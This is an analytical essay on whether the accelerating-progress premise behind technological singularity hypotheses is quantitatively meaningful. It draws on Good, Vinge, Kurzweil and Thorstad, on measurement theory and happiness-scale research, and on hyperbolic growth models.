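# Accelerating progress as a quantitative premise for the technological singularity

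## What is said to accelerate, and how the singularity depends on it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised break in human history caused by very rapid technological change or by machines far more intelligent than people. Many versions of the hypothesis start from the premise that technology advances faster and faster. Whether this premise is quantitative depends on what one measures and what one means by "faster", and writers on the singularity differ on both.

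The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He described the conversation in one sentence, gave no figures, date or cause, and did not say which ideas were von Neumann's and which were his own.

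The British statistician I. J. Good reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. They could teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one, and science would then develop explosively. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of improvement makes the next faster or larger. Good thought it more likely than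 not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century. His argument does not depend on how fast technology has advanced in the past.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) linked accelerating technological progress to the creation of superhuman intelligence. He called the acceleration the central feature of the century and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He read von Neumann as speaking of normal progress, which by itself would leave only "a glut of technical riches". The acceleration that matters in the essay begins once superhuman minds exist and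 create still more intelligent ones at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge based his forecast date instead on a trend in computer hardware that had followed an "amazingly steady curve".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made acceleration itself his main thesis. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that evolution, and technology as its continuation, uses the results of each stage to produce the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Kurzweil estimated that this rate doubles about every ten years, so that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. He also claimed "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. As an example, he said that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. *Singularity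 Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) describes his later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as the best-known defence of the singularity. In that book, Kurzweil set the date at around 2045 and wrote of a "rupture in the fabric of human history".

### A quantity, its growth and a break

Eden and colleagues draw from this literature what they call the Argument from Acceleration. Its premises are that technological progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to think the acceleration will last for at least several more decades, and that if it does, our achievements will become so great that they radically transform bodies, minds, societies and economies. Its conclusion is that this transformation will probably happen. Critics of the premises mostly dispute the forecast that acceleration will last. The physicist Theodore Modis, for example, argues that periods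 of apparent acceleration always level off. The claim about the past is criticized less, although the forecast is extrapolated from it.

Eden and colleagues identify a singularity hypothesis by two features, acceleration and discontinuity. A 2016 definition on the website of the book *Singularity Hypotheses* also includes superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, credits Eden and colleagues with a three-part scheme, which is more useful here. In this scheme, a singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, claims that it will undergo accelerated growth, and claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Specifying the quantity is a real addition, because a claim of acceleration is incomplete without it.

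Thorstad's own target is the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. The break comes when such agents hold human destiny in their hands, and most advocates think this would take machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel ask for two or three orders of magnitude; David Chalmers has in mind a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. (Thorstad doubts that intelligence will grow so fast, for reasons that belong to a later section.)

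Other writers use very different measures of acceleration. Eden and colleagues list Kurzweil's computations per second per dollar, the economic growth rate, the timing of milestones in evolution and history, and the astronomer Eric Chaisson's energy rate density, which is the flow of energy through a system relative to its mass. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin and Heidi Toffler used the total output of goods and services, which they said doubled every fifteen years in advanced societies, with the doubling time getting shorter. The American writer Henry Adams had proposed society's coal consumption as a measure as early as 1904. In 1909 he drew history as a curve approaching a vertical asymptote, with the singularity due by about 2025.

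These quantities can follow different trends. Coal consumption can level off while computing keeps getting cheaper, and computing can get cheaper for decades without a comparable rise in economic output. Inferring a break in one quantity from growth in another therefore requires a further step, which extrapolating the curve does not provide. At a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich, Eden (2010) asked "What, if anything, can be said to be accelerating?" and which metrics support the idea that progress is accelerating. Contributors to the 2012 volume received the same questions, and the range of quantities above suggests that the field was far from a common answer.

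### Nine meanings of "singularity"

Some versions of the hypothesis have no need of acceleration at all. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in use, often several of them in one text, Vinge's essay included. Five assert acceleration in some form:

- *Accelerating change*: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Kurzweil is the chief proponent.
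- *Self-improving technology*: better technology allows faster development of the next technology.
- *Intelligence explosion*: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, as in Good.
- *Complexity disaster*: growing interconnection raises the payoffs and also the instability, until a crisis forces different dynamics.
- *Infinite progress*: the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who find this plausible.

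The singularity can also mean an *inflexion point*, the middle of an S-shaped growth curve. Growth accelerates until that date and slows afterwards.

That leaves the *emergence of superintelligence*, the *prediction horizon* (a point past which people with our present knowledge cannot foresee events) and the *phase transition* (a shift to a new form of organisation, as when artificial minds succeed human ones). Any of these could happen after long, steady growth. Sandberg illustrates this with a small model, the "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays fixed at X while machine intelligence starts far below it and grows as a + bt. Machine intelligence gains the same amount b every year, so it passes the human level at time (X − a)/b without accelerating. People would probably experience this as sudden, because we are bad at distinguishing degrees of intelligence well below our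 own. The machines would seem to make no progress for years and then pass quickly through the narrow human range. Sandberg represents this impression as e^(a + bt), so perceived growth is exponential although actual growth is linear.

Sorting the hypotheses this way also shows which evidence bears on each. Long series on population, output or inventions can test whether some large process has sped up through history. Sandberg thought such data can probably neither support nor dispute the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon. The explosion does involve acceleration, but in a process that starts only when machines take over the work of improving machines.

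### Five kinds of growth

"Accelerating" can describe several shapes of curve, and the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing them, mainly by two measures of speed. Absolute growth is the amount a quantity rises per unit of time, while the growth rate is the proportional rise, such as 3% a year.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time is constant. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so doubling times keep shrinking. Logistic growth starts out close to exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Sandberg's example is a universe with a limited number of useful facts, each harder to find than the last. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve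 reaches infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up date.

Each curve in the table starts at 1 and runs for six steps. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 16. The hyperbolic curve is 6/(6 − t), where t is the number of steps.

| Growth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Amount added per step | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | constant | falls |
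| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | rises | constant |
| Double-exponential | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | rises | rises |
| Logistic | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 13.0 | rises, then falls | falls |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite | rises | rises |

The hyperbolic row is below the straight line at step 4 and level with it at step 5, but at step 6 it has no finite value. The double-exponential row has passed two billion by then, yet it stays finite at every date. A blow-up date therefore has little to do with how large a quantity has become so far. It is also a feature of an equation and doesn't imply that any real quantity will become infinite. Sandberg compares it with the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. In his view, a growth model that blows up probably signals a change to some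 other kind of growth, or the arrival of factors the model left out.

In the exponential row, the amounts added are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so each step is bigger than the last, but the growth rate is 100% every time. It is therefore correct to call this either acceleration or steady growth. The row bends upwards on an ordinary axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Vinge could therefore write of an accelerating century and an "amazingly steady" hardware trend in the same essay without contradicting himself.

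Thorstad distinguishes relative from absolute growth. Going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same growth as going from 2 to 4 by the usual, relative measure, and the same as going from 2 to 3 by the absolute measure. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, which is the weaker one, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both. Here, *absolute acceleration* means that the amount added per unit of time rises, and *rising growth rate* means that the proportional rate rises, so that doubling times shorten. Growth with a rising growth rate is *superexponential*. Absolute acceleration can occur even while the growth rate is falling. In the logistic row, the gains get bigger for four steps running, but the growth rate falls from the start.

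Kurzweil's statement that "the rate of progress doubles every decade" describes any exponential with a ten-year doubling time, since its absolute growth doubles whenever the quantity itself does. It doesn't require a rising growth rate, and neither does his figure of 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century. If each decade is counted at the pace reached by its end, which is 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the pace of 2001, the total is 20,460 years. (Letting the pace rise smoothly within each decade gives a little under 15,000.) The same counting gives Kurzweil's other figure, a century of progress in 25 calendar years. So the 20,000-year figure, the most quoted number in the literature on accelerating progress, is consistent with a constant growth rate of about 7% a year. The shrinking doubling times for computers are a separate and stronger claim, since they amount to growth of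 about 26% a year, then 41%, then 100%.

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calculated the same 7%. At that rate, humanity made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992, which "just can't be right" by any reasonable definition of human progress. This objection assumes that the rate was always 7%. If growth used to be slower, as Kurzweil believes, then more of the total progress came before 1992 and the two amounts are no longer equal. The objection still has some force, because Kurzweil equates the whole twentieth century with about 25 years of progress at the 2001 pace, and a ten-year doubling time assigns roughly seven of those to the 1990s alone.

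Whether that is absurd depends on what is being measured. For the number of transistors on a chip it would be an understatement, because a quantity that doubles every two years grows as much in the latest two years as in its entire previous history. For human well-being it is very hard to believe. CITP's post took "progress" to mean something like knowledge, understanding or well-being, though it expressed some doubt about what Kurzweil meant, and it is unclear whether it makes sense to say that such things have doubled. The unit of progress is also easy to confuse. Kurzweil's 2001 essay predicts that the next hundred years will bring 20,000 years of progress *at today's rate*, but the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of one of his talks says they will match the *last* 20,000 years. Progress was far slower for most of that period, so the summary's prediction is much weaker.

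For the singularity, the rate of growth matters as well as the kind. Thorstad calculates that exponentially growing intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold at 2% a year, but twenty years if it doubled every two years. In the hyperbolic model that he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

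Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, but exponential growth singles out no date. Every stretch of an exponential curve looks like every other once the vertical axis is rescaled, and the "knee" where it seems to take off moves when the units change. Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" and then concedes that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite". In his account, the rupture is for unenhanced humans, who at some point can no longer think fast enough to follow. An exponential version of the hypothesis therefore needs a threshold as well as a growth curve, and an explanation of where the threshold lies and why crossing it would change history.

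## Which scales allow talk of acceleration

The growth curves compared so far were sequences of plain numbers, in which the step from 8 to 16 is clearly bigger than the step from 4 to 8. Steps in knowledge, intelligence or technological progress are much harder to compare, because somebody has to assign the numbers first. A different assignment that fits the same facts equally well can turn an accelerating curve into a straight or flattening one. We can use measurement theory, the study of what numbers can express about things, to work out which claims of acceleration depend on that choice.

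### Types of scale

The standard classification comes from the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure sensation, and had ended without agreement. Stevens thought the committee was really arguing about the word "measurement". He defined it generously, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing anything they express:

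- On a *nominal* scale the numerals are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any two can change places.
- On an *ordinal* scale only the order counts, as with the hardness of minerals. Any increasing function of the numbers does equally well.
- On an *interval* scale equal differences have a meaning but the zero is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit or with calendar dates. One may multiply by a positive constant and add another constant.
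- A *ratio* scale has a true zero, as with length, counts and periods of time. One may only multiply by a positive constant, as in going from inches to feet.

Stevens also offered a quick test. If adding a constant to all the values does no harm, the scale is not a ratio scale. If the scale still serves its purpose after the values are squared or cubed, it is not even an interval scale. A historian's ratings of inventions from 1 to 10 for importance are probably not an interval scale, because it would be hard to explain what goes wrong when they are squared.

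According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens later added the *logarithmic interval* scale. On this scale, one may replace each value y with c·y^k, where c and k are positive. Equal ratios stay equal, but their size can change. With k = 2, for example, every doubling becomes a quadrupling.

The philosopher Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, turned the classification into a rule about statements. A statement that uses numbers is empirically meaningful only if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity as it was. "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" fails, since it depends on the unit. "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" passes. (Roberts, in a passage that *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* reprints, also traces the rule to Suppes and finds it implicit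 in Stevens.)

In one of Suppes's examples, a psychologist divides each person's test score by their age, although the scores only rank people. A seven-year-old with a score of 3 gets 0.43 points per year, and a twelve-year-old with a score of 7 gets 0.58. Since only the order of the scores matters, the 3 can be replaced with a 6, which gives the younger child 0.86 points per year, more than the older child. Comparisons of progress per year depend on the choice of numbers in the same way if the scale of progress is only ordinal.

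Definitions of superhuman intelligence differ in the scale they require. Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to rank above people, so an ordinal scale is enough. Chalmers compares the difference between machine and human with the difference between human and mouse, which requires an interval scale. Loosemore and Goertzel's two or three orders of magnitude make sense only on a ratio scale. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and saw no need to say what zero intelligence would be. Without a zero, "a thousand times as intelligent" has no definite meaning, unless "intelligence" stands for something else, such as computing speed.

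Statisticians have argued for nearly eighty years about how strictly to apply these restrictions. Stevens himself thought that averaging ordinal scores was improper but often fruitful, and that a ban would probably serve no good purpose. Mayo-Wilson, in *Measured Inference*, takes a middle position. A statistician needs no measurement theory to show that two sets of recorded numbers differ, but a scientist does need it to draw conclusions about the attribute behind them. The book's example is the psychologist Loftus's old criticism of memory experiments. Suppose the share of letters that people recall falls by about 25 percentage points in one group and 8 in another. If recall is a suitable nonlinear function of memory strength, these results can mean that memory strength fell by 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The inference that the first group forgets faster is safe if recall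 is a linear function of memory strength.

The same applies to a curve fitted to an index of technology. A good fit shows that progress has accelerated only if we also assume that the index is a linear function of progress, and this assumption usually goes unstated.

### What each claim requires

Suppose a quantity y rises over time and we replace it with z = f(y), where f is a smooth increasing function, so the order of levels stays the same. The table lists which choices of f preserve each kind of claim.

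| Claim | Holds under | Scale required |
|---|---|---|
| The level is rising; A has overtaken B | any increasing f | ordinal |
| Absolute growth is rising | f(y) = ay + b, a > 0 | interval |
| The growth rate is rising | f(y) = c·y^k, c and k > 0 | logarithmic interval |
| It grows 3% a year | f(y) = cy, c > 0 | ratio |
| It becomes infinite at date T | any increasing f that sends infinity, and only infinity, to infinity | ordinal, with infinity held in place |

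A ratio scale is enough for every row. To see where the second row comes from, write y′ for the speed at which y rises and y″ for the change in that speed. The chain rule gives

z′ = f′(y)·y′

z″ = f″(y)·y′² + f′(y)·y″

Because f′ is positive, the last term has the same sign as y″. The sign of the term before it depends on how f bends. Where f bends downwards, f″ is negative, and z slows down whenever y″ is smaller than −f″(y)·y′²/f′(y). There are always some histories with accelerating y that meet this condition. Where f bends upwards, some slowing histories likewise become accelerating ones. The rescaling therefore preserves the sign of absolute acceleration for all histories only if f″ is zero everywhere, which makes f a straight line.

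On an ordinal scale, a rising curve has no definite shape. For any history that rises continuously, we can choose a rescaling f that maps each level to the date on which the history reached it. The result is the straight line z = t, and a different f can produce any other rising curve. Sandberg's "linear takeover" therefore presupposes at least an interval scale of intelligence, because it contrasts actual linear growth with perceived exponential growth. If intelligence has only an order, the line and the exponential describe the same history equally well, and the only fixed point is the date on which the machines pass the human level.

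The same argument applies to growth rates, with ln y in place of y, because the growth rate y′/y is the slope of ln y. A rising growth rate keeps rising under every permitted change of scale from y to z only if each change makes ln z a linear function of ln y, which means z = c·y^k with c and k positive. The growth rate of z is then k times that of y at every date, so one rises exactly when the other does.

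An ordinary interval scale cannot support claims about growth rates, because moving its zero changes them. For example, the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 grows at a constant 100%, but adding 100 to each value gives 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, whose growth rate climbs from about 1% to 2%, 4% and 7%. A logarithmic interval scale allows values to be raised to any positive power, so it cannot in general support claims of absolute acceleration. The curve t² gains more each year, for instance, but its square root gains the same amount every year. Growth that is exponential or faster is an exception, because it shows absolute acceleration whichever positive power is used.

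A statement such as "it grows 3% a year" requires k to be exactly 1. If the width of a telescope mirror grows 3% a year, its area grows 6.09% a year, so a person who asks how fast telescopes are improving has to specify width or area. An interval scale would be enough for Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001, since the figure compares one amount of progress with another. The matching growth rate of 7% a year also requires a zero of progress.

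The claim that a curve blows up, or becomes infinite, at a date T holds under more rescalings than any other claim about the curve's shape. Taking logarithms, roots or powers of 1/(T − t) leaves it infinite at T and finite before. A scale with a ceiling removes the blow-up. Under f(y) = y/(1 + y), the same history becomes 1/(T − t + 1), which passes smoothly through 1 at date T. Rescaling can also create a blow-up. A test score that rises in a straight line to 100% becomes infinite when expressed as the ratio of right to wrong answers. Hyperbolic growth also has an exponent B, in the equation "growth rate = s·y^B", which depends more on the choice of scale than the date does. Replacing y by y^k changes B to B/k, so only the sign of B is independent of the choice of power.

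So far the measure of time has stayed fixed. Periods of time form a ratio scale, but one can also choose a different measure of time. With τ = −ln(T − t), the curve 1/(T − t) becomes e^τ, an ordinary exponential that continues forever. Sandberg mentions Frank Tipler's cosmological theory, in which a collapsing universe reaches its singularity in finite physical time but infinite subjective time. Calendar time is the natural choice for a forecast about human history, and it is the scale on which a blow-up date is stated.

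### The same machine, measured differently

If a computer's speed follows the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 jobs per hour, one can report its improvement in at least three ways.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per hour | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Share of the original waiting time saved | 0% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 points |

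Improvement accelerates in the first row, is linear in the second and slows down in the third. A company that sells computing by the job will care about the first row, and an engineer planning the next generation may think in doublings, as in the second. The third row matters to a person waiting for one job to finish, who saves half an hour in the first year and less than four minutes in the fourth. All three rows are acceptable measures of "progress in computing" if the phrase means only that computers get better.

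The second example is harder to dismiss because both measures are valid ratio scales. A machine performs 1/(T − t) operations per second at time t, so its speed grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at T. The time per operation is the reciprocal, T − t, which falls linearly to zero. If an operation takes ten seconds at the start and a second less each year, the speed rises from 0.1 to 0.11 operations per second in the first year, from 0.5 to 1 in the ninth, and from 1 to infinity in the tenth.

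A reader of the first graph sees an explosion coming, while a reader of the second sees steady improvement and would guess that the line must flatten before it reaches zero, since every operation takes some time. Both graphs show the same history and the same prediction, and measurement theory favours neither, because speed and duration are different quantities, each with its own zero. The proportional rate of change is the same on both graphs. In the limit of small steps, speed rises by the same percentage as duration falls, and that percentage grows as T approaches. Kurzweil's claim that the doubling times of computing speed per dollar are shrinking therefore comes out the same if one plots the cost of a computation and looks at the halving times.

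### How much rescaling matters in practice

This might be harmless if only absurd choices of f overturned real findings. Economists have argued over whether that is the case in research on happiness, where surveys ask people to choose among answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy".

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) asked when such answers show that one group is happier on average than another. Without assumptions about the distribution of happiness, the conditions are so strict that real data will probably never meet them. Among other things, nobody in the happier group may choose the lowest answer, and nobody in the other group may choose the highest. Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. That assumption settles the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread.

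Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with mean 1 and variance 1 in group A, and mean 0.8 and variance 1.4 in group B. Replace each person's happiness h by e^(ch), with c positive, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the upper end of the scale. A group with mean μ and variance σ² then has mean e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). The two groups have equal means at c = 1, and group B has the higher mean at any larger c, because more of its people are at the stretched end. If the less happy group has the smaller spread, stretching the lower end reverses the ranking instead.

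In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) applied such changes to nine well-known findings. One concerns a trend over time, the Easterlin paradox, in which people in some settings do not get happier as incomes rise. If one assumes that happiness follows a bell curve, average happiness in American data from 1973 to 2006 fell slightly as income per head grew. The spread of happiness also narrowed, so stretching the lower end of the scale reverses the trend. For the reversed trend to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the distribution of happiness has to be about as lopsided as that of American incomes, but in the opposite direction. In a ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria comes first if one stretches the upper end of the scale far enough and last if one stretches the lower end equally far. Where surveys offered four or more answers, Bond and Lang could also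 test whether different groups, or the same country in different years, used the answers in the same way, and they rejected this hypothesis every time.

The replies concern how people use such scales. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, showed that reversals require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and presented evidence that people use it roughly linearly. In German data, reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in new experiments that people's use of scales is only mildly non-linear, and replicated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers. The 2025 version of the paper (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) reported that the signs of effects were "remarkably robust" to such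 mild distortions but that their relative sizes were unreliable.

These replies seem persuasive about who is happier than whom, but they give much less support to claims of acceleration, which say that the change in the second period was larger than the change in the first. We can be confident that both changes were positive without knowing which was larger. In an example from Bond and Lang's appendix, the bell-curve assumption implies that a percentage point of unemployment lowers happiness in Europe as much as 1.73 points of inflation. Modestly stretching the upper end of the scale makes a point of each equally harmful, though both still lower happiness.

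Another option is to compare medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2022) does. Stevens had already pointed out that the middle case stays in the middle under any order-preserving change of scale. This helps with ranking groups but, again, not with measuring acceleration, because the distance between this year's median and last year's is as arbitrary as any other distance on an ordinal scale.

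Happiness scales are also easier to check than measures of progress, because experimenters can test how respondents use them. A list of important inventions comes from a few historians, whose standard for "important" may drift between the eighteenth century and the present, and nobody can go back and test that standard.

### Progress in many directions

Besides having a doubtful scale, progress has many components, which have not moved together. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008), born in 1956, argued that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. In his own lifetime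 he counted mainly the information age, with computing power doubling every 18 to 24 months, and the birth-control pill, which changed the culture profoundly but whose development was not accelerating. He noted that people had also walked on the moon, "with little to come of it".

Nordmann also rejected the chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity, which he took to be the basis for belief in acceleration. The chart rises steeply after 1750, but he argued that this reflects the spread of capitalism, with new markets and a finer division of labour, and that no consumer would equate these with technological progress.

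Readers of the article replied with long lists of their own, from microprocessors and container shipping to magnetic resonance imaging. One asked what metric to use, since the comparison depends on which innovations are selected. The objection to Nordmann is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who claims that progress has sped up. Nordmann weighed inventions by what they did for people's lives, and by that measure the doubling of computing power counts for rather little.

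His one statistic raises the problem of scale again. Suppose 20 of every 100 children die young and the number falls by 80%, to 4. A second fall of 80% brings it to 0.8. The two falls are proportionally equal, but the first saves 16 children and the second about 3. Measured in lives saved, progress against child mortality has to slow after large gains because fewer deaths are left to prevent.

Combining several components into one index requires weights, and the choice of weights can determine whether the index accelerates. Suppose that over five years computing speed goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and an index of health goes 0, 8, 12, 14, 15. Computing accelerates, while health improves more slowly each year. If both count equally, the yearly gains in the total are 9, 6, 6 and 9, so progress slows and then recovers. If health counts four times as much as computing, the gains are 33, 18, 12 and 12,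 so progress slows and then levels off at a steady rate. If computing counts ten times as much as health, the gains are 18, 24, 42 and 81, so progress accelerates throughout.

The rule for combining components also affects whether an index accelerates. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, a component that grows exponentially will eventually dominate any that grow more slowly, however small its weight. Such an index will therefore eventually accelerate if it includes computing speed. If the components are instead each raised to the power of their weight and multiplied, the growth rate of the index is the weighted average of their growth rates. With equal weights that add up to one, a component that doubles every year and one that stays constant give an index that grows at a steady 41% a year. The same problem arises in economic statistics, which use prices as weights, so the choice of prices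 affects measured growth.

Choosing weights in turn requires a goal. Nordmann's list of what his grandmother witnessed includes the atomic bomb. It surely belongs there as a feat of engineering, but anyone who measures progress by human safety would give it a negative weight. After Bond and Lang's paper on happiness appeared, Bond told Medical Xpress (2019) that measures drawing on many factors are better than those drawing on one, but that people find a single summary score "really seductive". Lang preferred to look at separate indicators, such as suicide, longevity and environmental damage.

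If every component accelerates on its own interval scale, every weighted sum with positive weights also accelerates, so the choice of weights does not matter. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids weights in a similar way, by requiring superiority in *every* intellectual activity. For technology as a whole, the condition that every component accelerates is very hard to meet, because it fails if even one component has levelled off, as the speed of passenger aircraft has.

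### Ways of fixing the scale

The most straightforward way to defend the acceleration premise is to replace "progress" with a physical or economic quantity, such as transistors on a chip, energy use, world output, or the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete. These quantities have a unit and a zero, so every claim in the table above is meaningful for them, and other people can check the figures. But a claim about transistors still needs a further argument to connect it to a break in human history. Defenders of the premise must also still choose among quantities, as the example of operations per second and seconds per operation shows, and they may be tempted to choose after seeing which graph looks more dramatic.

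A second approach is to treat steps on a scale as equal when they have equal effects. Chess ratings work this way, because a given gap in rating corresponds to the same expected score anywhere on the scale. Similarly, Mayo-Wilson allows that psychologists may treat recall rates as interesting in themselves if differences in those rates predict performance on other tasks. For technology, one could measure how many lives it saves, how many hours of work it replaces or how much people would pay to keep it.

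This makes acceleration meaningful, but only relative to the chosen consequence. The progress of the computer in the table above accelerates if the consequence is the number of jobs done and slows down if it is the time saved on one job. The choice is often also a moral one. Bond and Lang note that stretching the lower end of the happiness scale amounts to giving more weight to the least happy people. Someone who values medical advances by lives saved and someone who values them by what patients can pay could disagree about whether medicine is accelerating while agreeing on all the medical facts.

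The remaining defence appeals to simplicity, which has a respectable history in physics. Ernst Mach observed that different thermometer fluids expand at different rates. Before scientists chose a standard fluid, he argued, there was no fact about which one expands uniformly, and so none about which temperature intervals are equal. Henri Poincaré held that the procedures for judging two periods of time equal come from an unconscious preference for simple descriptions. In psychology, Gustav Fechner assumed that all just noticeable differences in a sensation are equal steps, and obtained a simple law in which sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If physicists may choose a temperature scale because it gives simple laws, it is not obvious why a theorist of technology may not do the same.

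Simplicity is too easy to achieve when there is only one curve to simplify, because every continuously rising history is exponential on some scale, linear on another and hyperbolic on a third. A theorist who picks the scale on which progress is exponential has adopted a convention, and cannot then present exponential progress as a discovery. The choice would need other support, such as evidence that the same scale also simplifies the relation between progress and research effort, or that several independent measures are linear functions of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists about measurement regard agreement between different procedures as a sign that they respond to the same facts.

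A stricter method is *conjoint measurement*, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964. It starts from two attributes and their joint effect, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas and its volume. If the order of the joint effects meets certain consistency conditions, one can construct scales for both attributes on which their contributions add up, even without a prior scale for either. Applying this to progress would require a second factor that works together with technology, and an outcome of the two that people can at least rank.

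Economists have a less demanding way to give technology a scale. In their growth models, "technology" is whatever raises the output that a given amount of labour and capital can produce, so its place in the production equation sets its scale. Replacing the technology level with its square would mean rewriting that equation, and would change the exponent in the law by which technology grows. If the model goes to infinity at a finite date, that date would stay the same.

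## Growth models in which progress feeds on itself

Growth models define a scale for technology and include a cause of its growth. People use part of what they produce to produce more, by building machines, raising children and doing research. Whether growth speeds up depends on how strongly each addition contributes to the next.

### From feedback to a blow-up date

Suppose that a quantity y contributes to its own growth. If doubling y exactly doubles the amount added each year, the growth rate stays constant. If the amount added more than doubles, the growth rate rises, and if it less than doubles, the growth rate falls. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, covers all three cases with one equation:

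y′ = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B, so each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied this equation to world population. They noted that exponential growth, where B = 0, requires no interaction between people, because two populations that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% combined. Once people copy each other's inventions or compete for the same land, their number affects the growth rate and B is not zero.

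To solve the equation for positive B, look at y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −B·y^(−B−1)·y′, and substituting for y′ leaves −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

When the line reaches zero, y is infinite. This happens at t = 1/(B·s·y₀^B), and since s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start,

time left = 1/(B × current growth rate)

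Starting from 3% growth with B = 1, the blow-up is 33 years away (1/0.03). With B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for gross world product, it is 61 years away. The first three doublings take 17, 8 and 4 years in the first case and 19, 13 and 9 in the second, while steady 3% growth doubles output every 23 years.

The predicted date of the singularity changes whenever growth departs from the curve. With B = 1, if growth falls from 3% to 2% a year, the time left rises from 33 years to 50. If growth stays at 3% for a decade instead of rising as the model predicts, the time left at the end of the decade is still 33 years, so the date is ten years later. Rescaling y to y^k doesn't change the date, because the changes in B and in the growth rate cancel out.

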